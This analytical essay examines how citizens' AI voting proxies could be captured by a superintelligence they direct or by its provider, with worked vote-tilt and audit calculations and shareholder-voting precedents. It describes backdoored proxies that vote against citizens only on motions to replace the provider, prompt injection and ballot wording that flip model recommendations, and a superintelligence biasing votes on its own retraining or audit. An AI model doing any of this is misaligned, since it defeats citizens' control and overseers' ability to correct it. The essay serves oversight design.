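# Capture of Citizens' AI Voting Proxies by the Superintelligence They Direct or by Their Provider

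## What an AI voting proxy is and how it could be captured

An AI voting proxy is an AI agent that models one citizen's views and votes on that citizen's behalf. Researchers have discussed such software since the 2000s as a way for people to take part in many more public decisions than they have time to study. They have begun building experimental versions since large language models arrived.

One proposal would use such proxies to steer a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Even if engineers build one that follows orders, somebody has to give the orders. If a president or a chief executive gives them, that person holds enormous power, so the democratic answer is for citizens to decide by vote what the superintelligence does. But a superintelligence involved in medicine, energy, budgets and defence would raise thousands of questions,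 most of them technical, and hardly anyone would read them all. The proxies would read them and cast most of the votes, and citizens would step in on the questions they care about.

Nobody has built this arrangement. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) describe the closest working system, which gave people AI representatives in discussions of AI safety policy. They offer three reasons for using representatives: people could contribute to far more discussions than they could attend, many of the topics would otherwise require training, and some choices depend on private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. But a citizen who cannot see the information behind a vote has a hard time checking the vote.

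The provider is the organisation that trains, hosts or updates the proxies. It might be a single company, and it might leave most of this work to the superintelligence, which would do it faster and better than any human team. A proxy is captured when its votes systematically serve someone other than its citizen, whether or not anyone intended it. If enough proxies were captured, the public would no longer be in charge, even though voting would continue as before.

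### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version of an AI voting proxy dates from January 2018 and comes from the physicist César Hidalgo. *Augmented Democracy* describes a "digital twin" for each citizen that predicts how its owner would vote on a bill before parliament. The twin uses questionnaires, the owner's corrections, and traces such as reading habits and purchases. Hidalgo argues that letting people vote online is not enough, because they lack the time and "cognitive bandwidth" to take part. Cities and parliaments have tried it, and few people voted. In Madrid, where residents could decide on about €30 million of public investment, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes.

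Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding trials, and thought the technology was far from ready. Language models have since brought it closer. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis partly based on joint work with Hidalgo, reports that personalised models could predict roughly 70 to 77 percent of people's choices between pairs of policies.

In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier imagined a device in your pocket that knows your wishes and continually votes in your name. He developed the idea in a book on AI and democracy with the data scientist Nathan Sanders. An extract from the book, *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), describes a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote, and that consult their owners when unsure or when an issue matters to the owner. *One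 Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) likewise assigns each citizen an AI agent. According to *Personal AI Could Replace Delegates In Crypto Governance, Says Ethereum Co-Founder*, Vitalik Buterin suggested personal AI voters for cryptocurrency's online organisations, where members vote on thousands of proposals, because attention is scarcer than turnout.

The phrase "political superintelligence" comes from Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, Hall uses it to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand politics and act on it, including a tireless delegate for every person. Hall does not mean a machine that rules, but worries at length about who owns the delegates. Clark (2026) discussed the essay in the newsletter *Import AI 451* and asked who controls such systems and what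 supervises that control. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the question concerns.

### The parts of a proxy

A proxy has several parts, and different people can access each one. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on their users' behalf, and most of these parts are visible there.

The bottom layer is the base model, the general AI model on which the provider builds personalised proxies. The company that trains it can alter it, and so can anyone who supplies the training data. The superintelligence can too, if it writes that data or grades the model's answers during training. Millions of proxies may share one base model, so a change to it reaches all of them. If a million proxies all decide alike, they amount to one representative, however many citizens they serve. Hidalgo illustrates this with a thought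 experiment in which every proxy runs the same algorithm, one that copies the votes of the local member of congress, and the result is today's representative democracy.

The proxy combines the base model with a record of the citizen's views. On Habermolt this record is a free-text memory, which the agent writes by interviewing the user and deciding what to keep. The user can edit the text, but the agent picks the questions and writes the notes, and whoever stores the file can change it. A detailed record is also useful to other people. Gudiño-Rosero warns that infrastructure meant to represent citizens could be used to monitor, influence or control them, especially under a government that turns authoritarian.

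Standing instructions govern how the proxy applies the record. The citizen writes some of them ("always ask me about schools") and the provider writes others, which the citizen may never see. A few words in these instructions can change how the proxy votes. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes an AI representative that votes as the person would from one that votes for the person's best interests, even against the person's preference. The two could vote in opposite ways on a sugar tax for someone who likes cheap soft drinks. Another instruction sets when the proxy must ask the citizen. Habermolt's agents can join a debate unprompted if they judge that they know enough about the user's views, and a provider that lowered that threshold would move decisions from people to agents without changing anyone's record.

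A proxy could also be captured through the information sources it uses to learn what a ballot question means. Whoever drafts the question, news publishers, search engines and outsiders with an interest in the result can all alter these sources. Hall found that small changes of wording could flip an AI's voting recommendations on shareholder proposals. In a thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects a language model, on models that summarise a group's opinions. The attacks changed the stance of the summary in 57.9 percent of cases, and in 20.2 percent once the thesis's defences were added. When a ballot concerns a superintelligence's own plans, the superintelligence may be the only one competent to write the briefing material.

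The host runs the computers, so it can swap the model, edit the record or add instructions without asking anyone. Hall writes that every AI delegate today runs on infrastructure that a model company controls, so the company can alter its behaviour at any time. Habermolt, however, lets people connect an agent that they run themselves. The provider then no longer controls the host, but the user still needs a base model, and few users could train one.

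Updates change a proxy that its citizen already trusts, and the provider decides when they arrive and what they contain. Even if a citizen's record stays exactly the same, a new base model can interpret it differently. Hidalgo recommended an open protocol, like email, with many independent hosts and a marketplace of algorithms, but conceded that such systems are much harder to update and improve. For a voting proxy, that drawback is partly a safeguard, since nobody can change every proxy overnight.

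Finally, the host, the network operator and the election authority all handle the vote between the proxy and the count, and any of them could drop or change it. A receipt proving how the proxy voted would let the citizen check, but secret ballots do without such receipts because an employer or a vote-buyer could use them to check too.

Early evidence suggests that citizens may do little to monitor their own proxies. Of 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one. The site sends each user a weekly email with one action to review, which another AI model selects by estimating which action is most likely to misrepresent the user. Whoever controls that model therefore has some control over which mistakes people see. Low and colleagues add that misrepresentation could distort collective decisions while participation appears broad, perhaps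 without the people affected ever noticing. Siddarth (2025), head of the Collective Intelligence Project, says in the talk *AI + Democracy* that auditing an agent has to take very little effort because people do not love participating.

### Tilt, backdoor and drift

The definition of capture includes the word "systematically" because a captured proxy departs from its citizen's views in a consistent direction. A proxy that misreads its citizen at random is inaccurate but not captured, since nobody gains from its errors.

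A tilt is a small, steady error in one direction across many votes. Suppose a ballot is about whether the superintelligence should run a city's power grid, and a citizen's record doesn't show how they would vote. A fair proxy might vote yes in 50 out of 100 such cases, and a tilted one in 53. No single citizen could tell the tilt from the ordinary mistakes of a proxy that is right about three quarters of the time.

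A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. A proxy with a backdoor could vote faithfully on taxes, schools and roads for ten years, then vote against the citizen's wishes to block a ballot that would replace its provider. Its earlier votes would be no evidence against the backdoor, and an auditor who didn't test that question would find nothing wrong.

Drift is the gradual movement of a proxy away from its citizen's views, through updates, interaction or neglect. For example, a woman tells her proxy that she favours nuclear power, then changes her mind after an accident but never updates the record, so the proxy keeps voting for reactors. Across a population, such neglect may scatter votes in all directions. Drift becomes capture when something pulls many proxies the same way, and there are signs that ordinary use can do that. Hall's group found that AI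 agents given repetitive, grinding tasks more often took on the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, and reading ten thousand ballot questions a year is also repetitive work. Anthis and colleagues point to earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards the underlying model's leanings during a debate.

None of the people in those experiments wanted the result, which is what separates unintended capture from deliberate capture. In deliberate capture, somebody decides to skew the votes, such as a manager who orders a backdoor or an engineer who slips one in. A superintelligence with plans of its own could also do it. Unintended capture could come from a lopsided set of training texts or a habit of scoring cautious answers higher. The count comes out the same either way, but the two kinds need different remedies, because the threat of prison may deter the manager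 but can't fix the training texts.

### The circularity argument

When the superintelligence itself is the provider, or does the provider's work, there is a more basic worry, and it takes four steps.

1. The superintelligence does what the vote decides.
2. Proxies cast most of the vote.
3. The superintelligence helps to make the proxies.
4. So the superintelligence takes orders that it helped to write, and its obedience is partly obedience to itself.

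In symbols, let *c* stand for the citizens' views and *S* for the superintelligence. The proxies' votes depend on both, so write them as P(*c*, *S*). Counting them gives an order, V(P(*c*, *S*)), which *S* then carries out. *S* appears on both sides. Everything turns on how much the *S* inside the brackets matters. If equally competent proxies from another builder would always produce the same orders, the loop is harmless. If some orders would come out differently, then on those questions the builder has a say that no one voted to give it. (The comparison does not reveal which builder got the citizens right. For that, somebody has to ask the citizens.)

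A small version of the loop has already come up in a discussion of which rules should govern OpenAI's own systems. In *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, Perrigo recalls a 2023 interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "mass-scale direct democracy" and said that AI could chat with everybody and get their actual preferences. If OpenAI's models held those chats, they would be collecting the preferences meant to bind them.

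Society would be under strong pressure to let the superintelligence work on the proxies. A careful society could forbid this, which is why step 3 looks like the easiest step to deny. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an online essay, argues that a person with a cheap AI representative should expect to lose to a corporation with a much stronger one. One reader proposed in response that the government run a giant parliament and assign every citizen an equally powerful AI. This would deal with the inequality, but a single operator would then run every proxy. And if the stronger proxy tends to win, the superintelligence is the most capable builder available. Even proxies built without it would need someone to explain what each option on the ballot would do, so a superintelligence banned from training proxies could still brief them.

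Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, describes a similar regress in political theory in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). He considers a superintelligence that people judge by its results. To do this they need good measures, but the superintelligence may be the only party able to tell whether the measures capture what people value. The comparison is loose because Rost's superintelligence holds authority of its own, while the one in the proposal only takes orders. In both cases, though, people cannot supervise the superintelligence if they depend on it for the means of supervision.

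Ordinary politics also has circles of this sort, and democracies tolerate them. Legislators draw the boundaries of the districts that elect them, and civil servants write the briefings that ministers rely on when giving civil servants orders. Both arrangements invite abuse, but a voter in a gerrymandered district still has her own opinion and can get angry. Proxy votes lack this protection when citizens stop checking what their proxies do.

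### The obedience dilemma

One objection is that guarding the proxies is wasted effort whether or not the superintelligence is obedient. An obedient superintelligence would not bias the proxies, because the citizens never asked it to. A disobedient one would ignore the vote as soon as the vote got in its way, so even perfectly honest proxies would change nothing.

The second half is right about the extreme case. Secure ballots don't help against a system that is willing and able to defy everyone, and Rost also sets that case aside by assuming a system that at least tries to fulfil its mandate. The weakness is the assumption that a system either obeys fully or revolts openly.

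If a superintelligence with slightly wrong aims ignored a vote, people would notice and try to shut it down. A bias in the proxies would not attract the same attention. The system need not plan this bias, since researchers have observed language models passing traits to other models through training data that looked harmless. The risk also depends on why the system obeys. Rost lists three ways a superintelligence might come to accept correction. It might value being correctable, it might lack the ability to resist, which would contradict its description as a superintelligence, or engineers might build constraints that it cannot get round. Such constraints could bind the system to the official count without limiting what it does beforehand, so it could carry out every vote exactly and still influence how the votes are cast.

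The superintelligence or its provider would gain most from influencing votes about the superintelligence itself, such as whether to retrain it, admit outside auditors or change the provider. Voters can reverse a bad decision about roads once they see the results, but bias in votes on oversight is harder to undo because it works against the measures that would expose it.

Obedience also requires a clear instruction, and "build proxies that represent the citizens" is not clear. It leaves open whether a proxy should follow its citizen's preferences or interests, and what it should do when the citizen's views contradict each other, as most people's do. A contributor to *constituency sized ai congress*, an online discussion of AI representatives, remarks that what people claim to want often conflicts with how they want the government to act, and gives housing as the example. Many people deplore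 homelessness but oppose every new building near them. Even a willing and honest builder must pick a default for such cases, which then goes into millions of proxies. Citizens could vote on the main defaults without proxies, and that seems wise for the founding rules. But they could not vote on every gap this way without having to read thousands of questions again.

The system might also obey someone other than the voters. Hall asks whether an agent told to lodge a complaint against the company that builds its model would do as you ask or as the company would like. An agent that sided with the company might be perfectly obedient, but to the company rather than to you. Likewise, a superintelligence that voters direct but a provider maintains could adjust the proxies on the provider's instruction, then faithfully carry out the resulting vote. This way out of the dilemma requires the least speculation,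 since companies already have that kind of control over the agents they run. Hall's remedy is a duty of loyalty to the user, like a lawyer's or a trustee's, with technical means of detecting a breach.

How much damage a leaning does, whatever its origin, depends on how many proxies share it and on how close the votes are.

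## How a small shared tilt can decide a vote: a worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. Ten million citizens each have a voting proxy, and the proxies are voting on a motion to have the superintelligence run the national power grid. Of these citizens, 48 percent support the motion and 52 percent oppose it, so it would fail by 400,000 votes if every proxy voted as its citizen would.

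If 5 percent of the proxies on each side vote the wrong way at random, 240,000 supporters are counted as voting against and 260,000 opponents as voting in favour. The errors nearly cancel, and the motion still fails with 48.2 percent. With this many proxies, chance typically moves the total by about 700 votes from that result, far too few to make up the 180,000 votes the motion needs to reach half.

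Now suppose 9 percent of the opponents' proxies err instead of 5 percent, while the supporters' proxies err as often as before. Another 208,000 opponents' votes are cast in favour. The motion gets 50.3 percent and passes, although about 98 in 100 citizens' votes are the same as before.

Human voters can go wrong in the same way. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, argues that voters' errors tend to be systematic, so they add up instead of cancelling out. This contradicts the hope of some political economists, known as the Miracle of Aggregation, that ignorant voters' mistakes balance out.

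When a race is close enough, a much smaller change is enough to decide it. *Small Vote Manipulations Can Swing Elections* (Di Franco, Petro et al., 2004) recalculates the 2000 US presidential election, assuming that 90 percent of voters used electronic machines and that each machine served 200 people. Someone who altered the master copy of the software to switch one vote per machine from Bush to Gore would have made Gore president, with 291 electoral votes to 246. Officials who noticed such a change might have dismissed it as noise.

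### The condition for a reversal

Let *q* be the share of citizens who support the motion and *e* the ordinary error rate. Let *s* be the tilted provider's share of the market, and *t* the extra error that its tilt adds among opponents' proxies. The share of votes in favour is then

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)(*e* + *st*).

The motion passes if this exceeds one half, which happens when

*st* > (½ − *q*)(1 − 2*e*) / (1 − *q*).

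In the power grid vote, the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.52, or about 0.035, so the provider's market share times its extra error among opponents must exceed about 3.5 percentage points.

| Provider's market share | Extra error needed among opponents | Total error rate among those opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 points | 8.5% |
| 80% | 4.3 points | 9.3% |
| 10% | 34.6 points | 39.6% |

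The 9 percent error rate that wins the vote for a monopolist falls just short for a provider with 80 percent of the market, where the motion gets 49.9 percent. A provider with 10 percent would have to get two opponents' votes in five wrong, and its customers would probably notice, which is an argument for dividing the market among many providers. (The table assumes that each provider's customers split on the motion as the whole public does. A provider that mostly served opponents could manage with a smaller tilt.)

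*Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2014) derives an equivalent condition for a different purpose. In it, a large group, the Masses, and a smaller one, the Elites, have conflicting interests, and members of both sometimes mistake their own interests. If the Elites are a fifth as numerous and vote in their own interest 70 percent of the time, the Masses need to do so only 54 percent of the time to win. The power grid vote leaves far less room for error because the two sides are nearly equal in size. If supporters' proxies are right 95 percent of the time, opponents win only if theirs are right more than about 91.5 percent of the time.

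The threshold is lower in a closer vote, falling from 3.5 points to 1.8 with 49 percent support and to less than 0.2 with 49.9 percent. Less accurate proxies lower it too, because random mistakes pull the count towards 50 percent, so a smaller tilt can change the result. The 5 percent error rate assumed here may be optimistic. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models vote as real people, based on descriptions of them, and in two-way US elections the models matched the people's choices 84.5 percent of the time. An error rate of 15.5 percent would cut the threshold to about 2.7 points. Those were older models, and the collective results matched the humans' better than the individual ballots did. But that resilience was greatest under rules that share a budget fairly among many projects, so it may not carry over to a yes-or-no motion, which has only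 one winner.

Proxies can also be tilted and still have a high accuracy figure. Suppose the provider's proxies cast the wrong vote for 3 percent of supporters and 7 percent of opponents. The motion passes with 50.2 percent, but overall accuracy falls only from 95 percent to 94.9. The provider could truthfully publish that figure, and citizens could not detect the tilt from it.

### Why ten million votes don't wash out a shared error

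The belief that large numbers make up for individual mistakes has support in the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. The theorem concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and their errors are independent, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 1. Goodin and Spiekermann calculate that when each person is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 100 people is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,000 is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

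A proxy is "right" when it votes as its citizen would, so the correct vote differs between citizens, but the reasoning still applies. If proxies on both sides are equally accurate, do better than a coin toss and make independent errors, a large enough electorate will almost always get the result its majority wanted.

The weak point is the assumption that votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming this just because no voter influences another. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same lying witness. Similarly, two proxies that never exchange a message may share a base model, its training texts and the briefing on the motion. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, recounts a 2004 result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if all voters rely on a few unreliable sources, even a huge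 electorate is no more reliable than those sources. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) conclude, more mildly, that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

How much a given correlation costs can be put as an effective number of voters. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' errors, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. Correlation makes the average of *n* votes vary more, by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The number of independent votes whose average would vary by the same amount is therefore

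*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies it to teams of language models and shows that if ρ stays constant as the team grows, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, ten million proxies count as about 100 voters, and another ten million would add almost nothing.

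Very little copying is enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. In a classic model of dependent voting, each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise decides alone. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into covariances and correlations. In the simplest case, where the leader is right as often as everyone else, the correlation is the square of the probability of copying. So if each proxy followed its citizen's record nine times in ten and the base model's opinion one time in ten, ρ would be 0.01.

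The jury theorem survives some correlation. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state a theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992, which gives a minimum probability that the majority is right. For equally accurate voters with equal correlations, it works out as

(*p* − ½)² / [(*p* − ½)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*],

where *m* is the effective number of voters. If ten million independent voters are each right 55 percent of the time, this guarantees a correct majority with a probability of at least 99.999 percent. At ρ = 0.01 the guarantee falls to about 50 percent. The true probability may be well above that floor, but the extra millions of voters no longer raise the floor.

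Pivato extends Ladha's result to many other voting rules, provided that the average covariance between voters shrinks as the electorate grows. This condition is plausible for people who each talk to a few friends, but it fails if every new proxy runs on the same base model, because the ten-millionth proxy is then as strongly correlated with the first as the second was.

In the power grid vote, independent errors would keep the error rate among opponents within a few hundredths of a percentage point of 5 percent. With ρ = 0.01, the rate would typically vary by about 2.2 points (one standard deviation), so the 3.5-point shift needed to reverse the result would no longer be unusual. The shift has to favour one side, though. A fault that made all proxies equally less accurate would bring the count closer to 50 percent, but would reverse the result only if they were wrong more than half the time.

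Measured correlations between language models are much higher than 0.01. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 short reading problems and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Personalised proxies' errors should be less correlated, because their citizens' records differ, while Kohli's models all had the same task. Even so, 0.01 looks optimistic.

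Letting proxies debate before they vote, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, could make the problem worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave difficult arithmetic problems to 30 copies of one model. When each copy reviewed only its own work, the group's answers were about as varied as those of six independent agents. When the copies read each other's answers, the equivalent number of independent agents fell to 1.8.

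### What a citizen can see and what an audit can see

A citizen who opposes the power grid motion, and others like it, might check 20 of her proxy's votes. She should expect one error from a fair proxy and 1.8 from a tilted one. Twenty votes are too few to tell the two apart, because a fair proxy will make two or more errors about 26 percent of the time, and a tilted one will make fewer than two about 45 percent of the time. She also sees only her own side, so even if she found three errors, she would not know whether supporters' proxies made errors just as often.

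A pooled audit compares many proxies' votes with what their citizens say they wanted. The auditor picks citizens at random, asks how they would have voted, and only then shows them how their proxy voted. The auditor counts the errors on each side separately. With 630 votes from each side, the auditor should find about 32 errors among supporters and 57 among opponents. If the proxies were fair, chance would produce a gap of 18 or more about one time in 40. With the tilt, the audit would find a gap that large about four times in five. A single citizen checking 20 votes a year would need more than 30 years to collect 630, and the provider would have updated the proxy many times by then.

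The sample an auditor needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the tilt's size, so detecting a tilt just large enough to reverse a close vote takes a very large sample. If support stood at 49.9 percent, the smallest tilt that could reverse the result would be about 0.18 points, and an auditor would need about 280,000 votes on each side for the same chance of finding it and the same risk of a false alarm. A higher error rate also increases the sample needed. At the 15.5 percent error rate in the experiment by Majumdar and colleagues, finding the smallest tilt that could reverse the original 48 percent vote would take about 3,600 votes on each side, compared with about 820 at an error rate of 5 percent.

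All this assumes that the tilt is present in every vote, so that any random sample contains it, which is not true of a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor acts on just one of ten thousand ballot questions a year, a motion to replace the provider. If an auditor samples 1,260 votes from the whole year, there is about a 12 percent chance that the sample includes any vote on that motion, and a single vote would not be enough to prove a tilt. A 4-point rise in errors on that question adds only 0.0004 points to the year's average.

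The auditor could instead take 1,260 votes on every question, or 12.6 million answers a year, which is only a little more than one per citizen. But with a false alarm one time in 40, about 250 questions a year would be wrongly flagged, and a stricter test would need larger samples. It would take less work to audit heavily only the votes that concern the superintelligence or its provider, delaying each result until the audit is finished. The delay is essential because a motion to abolish the audit could otherwise take effect before anyone had checked the vote. Choosing which votes to audit is harder, since whoever designs the backdoor could tie it to a dull technical amendment that no auditor thought worth checking.

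## Shareholder voting: proxies run by the company being voted on, or by a few advisers

Shareholders have long let others vote for them, so company elections offer some evidence about how voting by proxy can go wrong. Every year the shareholders of a listed company vote on its directors, its executives' pay and any proposals from other shareholders, usually with one vote per share. In company law a "proxy" is the authority to vote another person's shares, whether or not AI is involved. An American oil company now uses such authority to cast some of its own shareholders' votes. A few advisory firms, and lately AI systems, guide the votes of large investors at thousands of companies.

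### Exxon's standing instruction

In September 2025 ExxonMobil announced that retail investors, the individuals who buy shares for themselves, could give it a standing instruction to vote their shares as its board recommends at every future meeting. ExxonMobil's *Your shares, your say* (2025) gives low turnout as the reason. Individuals own nearly 40 percent of the company's shares, but only one in four of them votes. Spending just five minutes on each item put to a vote in 2024 at the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, would have taken a year of full-time work. Advocates of AI voting proxies make much the same case about citizens.

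Federal rules limit a proxy to the next annual meeting, so that companies can't collect votes before shareholders have the relevant information. Exxon asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, not to recommend enforcing those rules against the programme, and the staff agreed in a letter of September 15, 2025. The legal case for the programme rests on treating silence as consent. In its request, which City of Hollywood Police Officers’ Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) reproduces, Exxon argued that a participant who receives a yearly reminder and doesn't cancel has in effect renewed the instruction.

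The safeguards are fairly generous. Joining is free and voluntary. Participants can let the instruction cover every vote, or exclude contested board elections and any merger, acquisition or sale of a business that needs shareholders' approval. Exxon reminds them once a year that they belong to the programme, and sends those on the broader option another reminder before a contested election or a merger vote. They can cancel at any time, or override the instruction at any meeting by casting a vote by hand. An outside firm, Broadridge, runs the enrolment site, according to ExxonMobil's *One share, One vote*.

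The timing favours the board, though. ExxonMobil casts all the participants' votes on or about the day it files the proxy statement, the document that sets out the questions and the board's advice. In 2026 it did this on April 8, seven weeks before the meeting. A participant who disagreed with the board on a question had to notice that question after the company had already cast her vote on it.

### The critics' case and Exxon's reply

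The Hollywood police pension fund sued Exxon and its directors in October 2025, arguing that the rules require management to win shareholders' active and informed consent and that the programme relies on inertia instead. As evidence of motive, it pointed to shareholders' election in 2021 of three directors whom the board had opposed, and to Exxon's 2024 lawsuit against two investors to keep their climate proposal off the ballot. After the 2026 meeting, a federal judge in New Jersey transferred the case to Texas because its connection to New Jersey was too weak, as reported in Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas*. The transfer did not decide whether the programme is lawful.

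Other critics focused on the lack of choice. As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* objects that Exxon offers no equivalent standing vote against management. New York City's Comptroller, who looks after the city's pension funds, put a proposal to the May 2026 meeting asking for several independent options, which might include customised policies or a general policy of voting against management.

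ExxonMobil answered in its proxy statement that such an option would be illegal. Directors must act in what they believe are the company's best interests, so in Exxon's view the company cannot ask shareholders for votes against the board's advice. Exxon added that anyone else was free to start a different programme.

In *Notice of Exempt Solicitation*, the Comptroller's letter to fellow shareholders, Levine (2026) replied that Exxon already sends out ballots on which people can vote against the board, and nobody thinks that breaches the directors' duties. Levine added that a company convinced a proposal is illegal can ask to leave it off the ballot but must supply a lawyer's opinion, and that Exxon had not asked. In *Comment on New York City Comptroller’s Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026), ExxonMobil says it included the proposal because no precedent existed and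 it respects shareholders' rights.

Levine's comparison with ordinary ballots is good, but it doesn't cover everything in the proposal. Marking "against" on a ballot is different from using a service that opposes the board on every question before the questions are known. Directors would understandably not want to run such a service. An option to follow an independent adviser seems harder to refuse. If Exxon is right that a board's duties prevent it from offering a neutral voting service on its own conduct, somebody else should run the service.

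The vote on the Comptroller's proposal was also a small, real case of the circularity described earlier. The board opposed the proposal, and both versions of the standing instruction covered it, so unless participants intervened, Exxon voted their shares against giving them any other option.

By March 2026, holders of 150 million shares, about 3.6 percent of the total, had enrolled. The Comptroller's proposal received 23.5 percent support, according to preliminary figures in ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026). Shareholders at the same meeting approved, with 71.3 percent support, a plan to move the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas, which Levine had opposed as a threat to shareholders' rights. Neither result would have changed if every enrolled share had been voted the other way, because more than 3.6 billion shares were represented.

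A larger programme could matter a good deal. Suppose that institutions own 60 of every 100 shares and vote them all, and that individuals vote 10 of their 40. A proposal then needs more than 35 of the 70 votes. If Exxon also voted the other 30 shares, a proposal that the board opposed would need more than 50 of those 70 votes, or just over 71 percent. A 2017 proposal for a report on climate policy and the company's business won 62.1 percent and would have failed. Full enrolment is an extreme case. At the level reached by March 2026, the share needed rises from 50 percent to only about 52.6, assuming that the enrolled shares would otherwise have gone unvoted. But other companies may copy the programme. SEC staff have said that companies following it closely don't need a letter of their own, although the staff want companies to talk to them first, according to *SEC Grants No-Action Relief for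 Retail Voting Program* by Breheny, Fox and colleagues at the law firm Skadden.

Not all of this is capture. Exxon told the SEC that about 90 percent of the retail investors who had voted over five years supported all of the board's recommendations. A shareholder who trusts the board and tells Exxon to vote as it recommends is getting what she asked for. That rule and its bias toward the board are disclosed, so she can predict every vote the company will cast for her. A biased AI voting proxy would supposedly be following her own views, so she would have no such rule to check its votes against.

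A participant in the programme may lose confidence in the board but ignore the reminders, so her votes would keep supporting the directors against her wishes. Non-voters may also differ from the voters behind the 90 percent figure. Institutions own most of Exxon and vote separately, so they could still defeat a board that lost their support. If citizens cast nearly every vote through proxies, there would be no such independent majority to outvote the proxies.

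### Two advisory firms and an AI replacement

Large investors have a different problem. They own shares in thousands of companies and face far more questions than their staff can study, so many turn to proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. Andrew Hall's *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* (Free Systems) reports that two of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, hold more than 90 percent of the market. It also cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing a vote by 20 percentage points, several times the shift that reversed the power grid vote.

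Even so, the advisers can lose. Both opposed Exxon's move to Texas, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Scorched Earth to Mars* (2026) notes, and it passed easily. Their opposition could still have lowered support by 20 points, because the plan might otherwise have won about 90 percent. But the result shows that many large shareholders either ignored the advice or never relied on it.

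In January 2026 JPMorgan replaced outside advisers with an in-house AI system, Proxy IQ, to help vote on about $7 trillion of clients' assets. Hall describes the attraction as independence from advisers whom critics accuse of ideological bias and one-size-fits-all recommendations. But someone at JPMorgan must decide which principles the system applies, and Hall points out that much of the ideology may move into its instructions. When Hall wrote, the bank had revealed almost nothing about how the system would work. American funds must publish their votes each year, so outsiders can compare Proxy IQ's record with the advisers' recommendations, but the votes won't reveal the instructions behind them or which choices a person made.

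Hall built two such systems to see what they might be like. The first was a personal delegate based on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. It worked from a description of Hall's views on corporate governance, including a liking for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. Hall tested it on a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks connected with its AI. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons Hall recognised as Hall's own. Hall then altered the text of the proposal, and the delegate recommended voting yes.

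For the other delegate, Hall gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructions based on ISS's principles and had it assess 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, its recommendations matched ISS's on more than 90 percent of them. Agreement changed noticeably when the instructions stressed "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". The ISS instructions made the model harder to sway, but Hall still reversed its recommendation on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes by changing the text.

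These were quick tests by one person. If the ISS delegate matched 32 of the 35 recommendations, the lowest number that exceeds 90 percent, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent. It may also have seen some of ISS's recommendations during training. Newer models may resist the changes that fooled these two. Still, the agreement with ISS suggests that an investor could drop the firm and keep its leanings. Hall took the idea for the experiment from a financial columnist, who wondered whether fund managers would train their voting AIs on the advisers' past recommendations. If they did, ISS's leanings could persist after its contracts ended, and clients might believe they had a new and independent source of advice.

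### Writing the question for the proxies

The reversed recommendations show that someone who knew how a proxy responds to language could steer it just by changing the wording of the ballot question.

Hall imagines a 2028 California ballot with a housing measure whose drafters tested its wording on the major AI models, much as campaigns now test slogans on focus groups. Such testing is easier when a few models cast most of the votes. If three systems cast 80 percent of shareholders' votes, a company or an activist can study those three models instead of persuading millions of people.

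A superintelligence that drafted its own ballot questions would be very well placed to do this. It would often be the natural author, since many questions would concern technical plans it had drawn up. It could test thousands of versions of a motion on its own copies of widely used base models, then submit the one that won the most votes. Every sentence might be accurate, and the system would not have broken any rule against tampering with proxies. In a close vote, the best wording would only have to change the votes of a few percent of the proxies.

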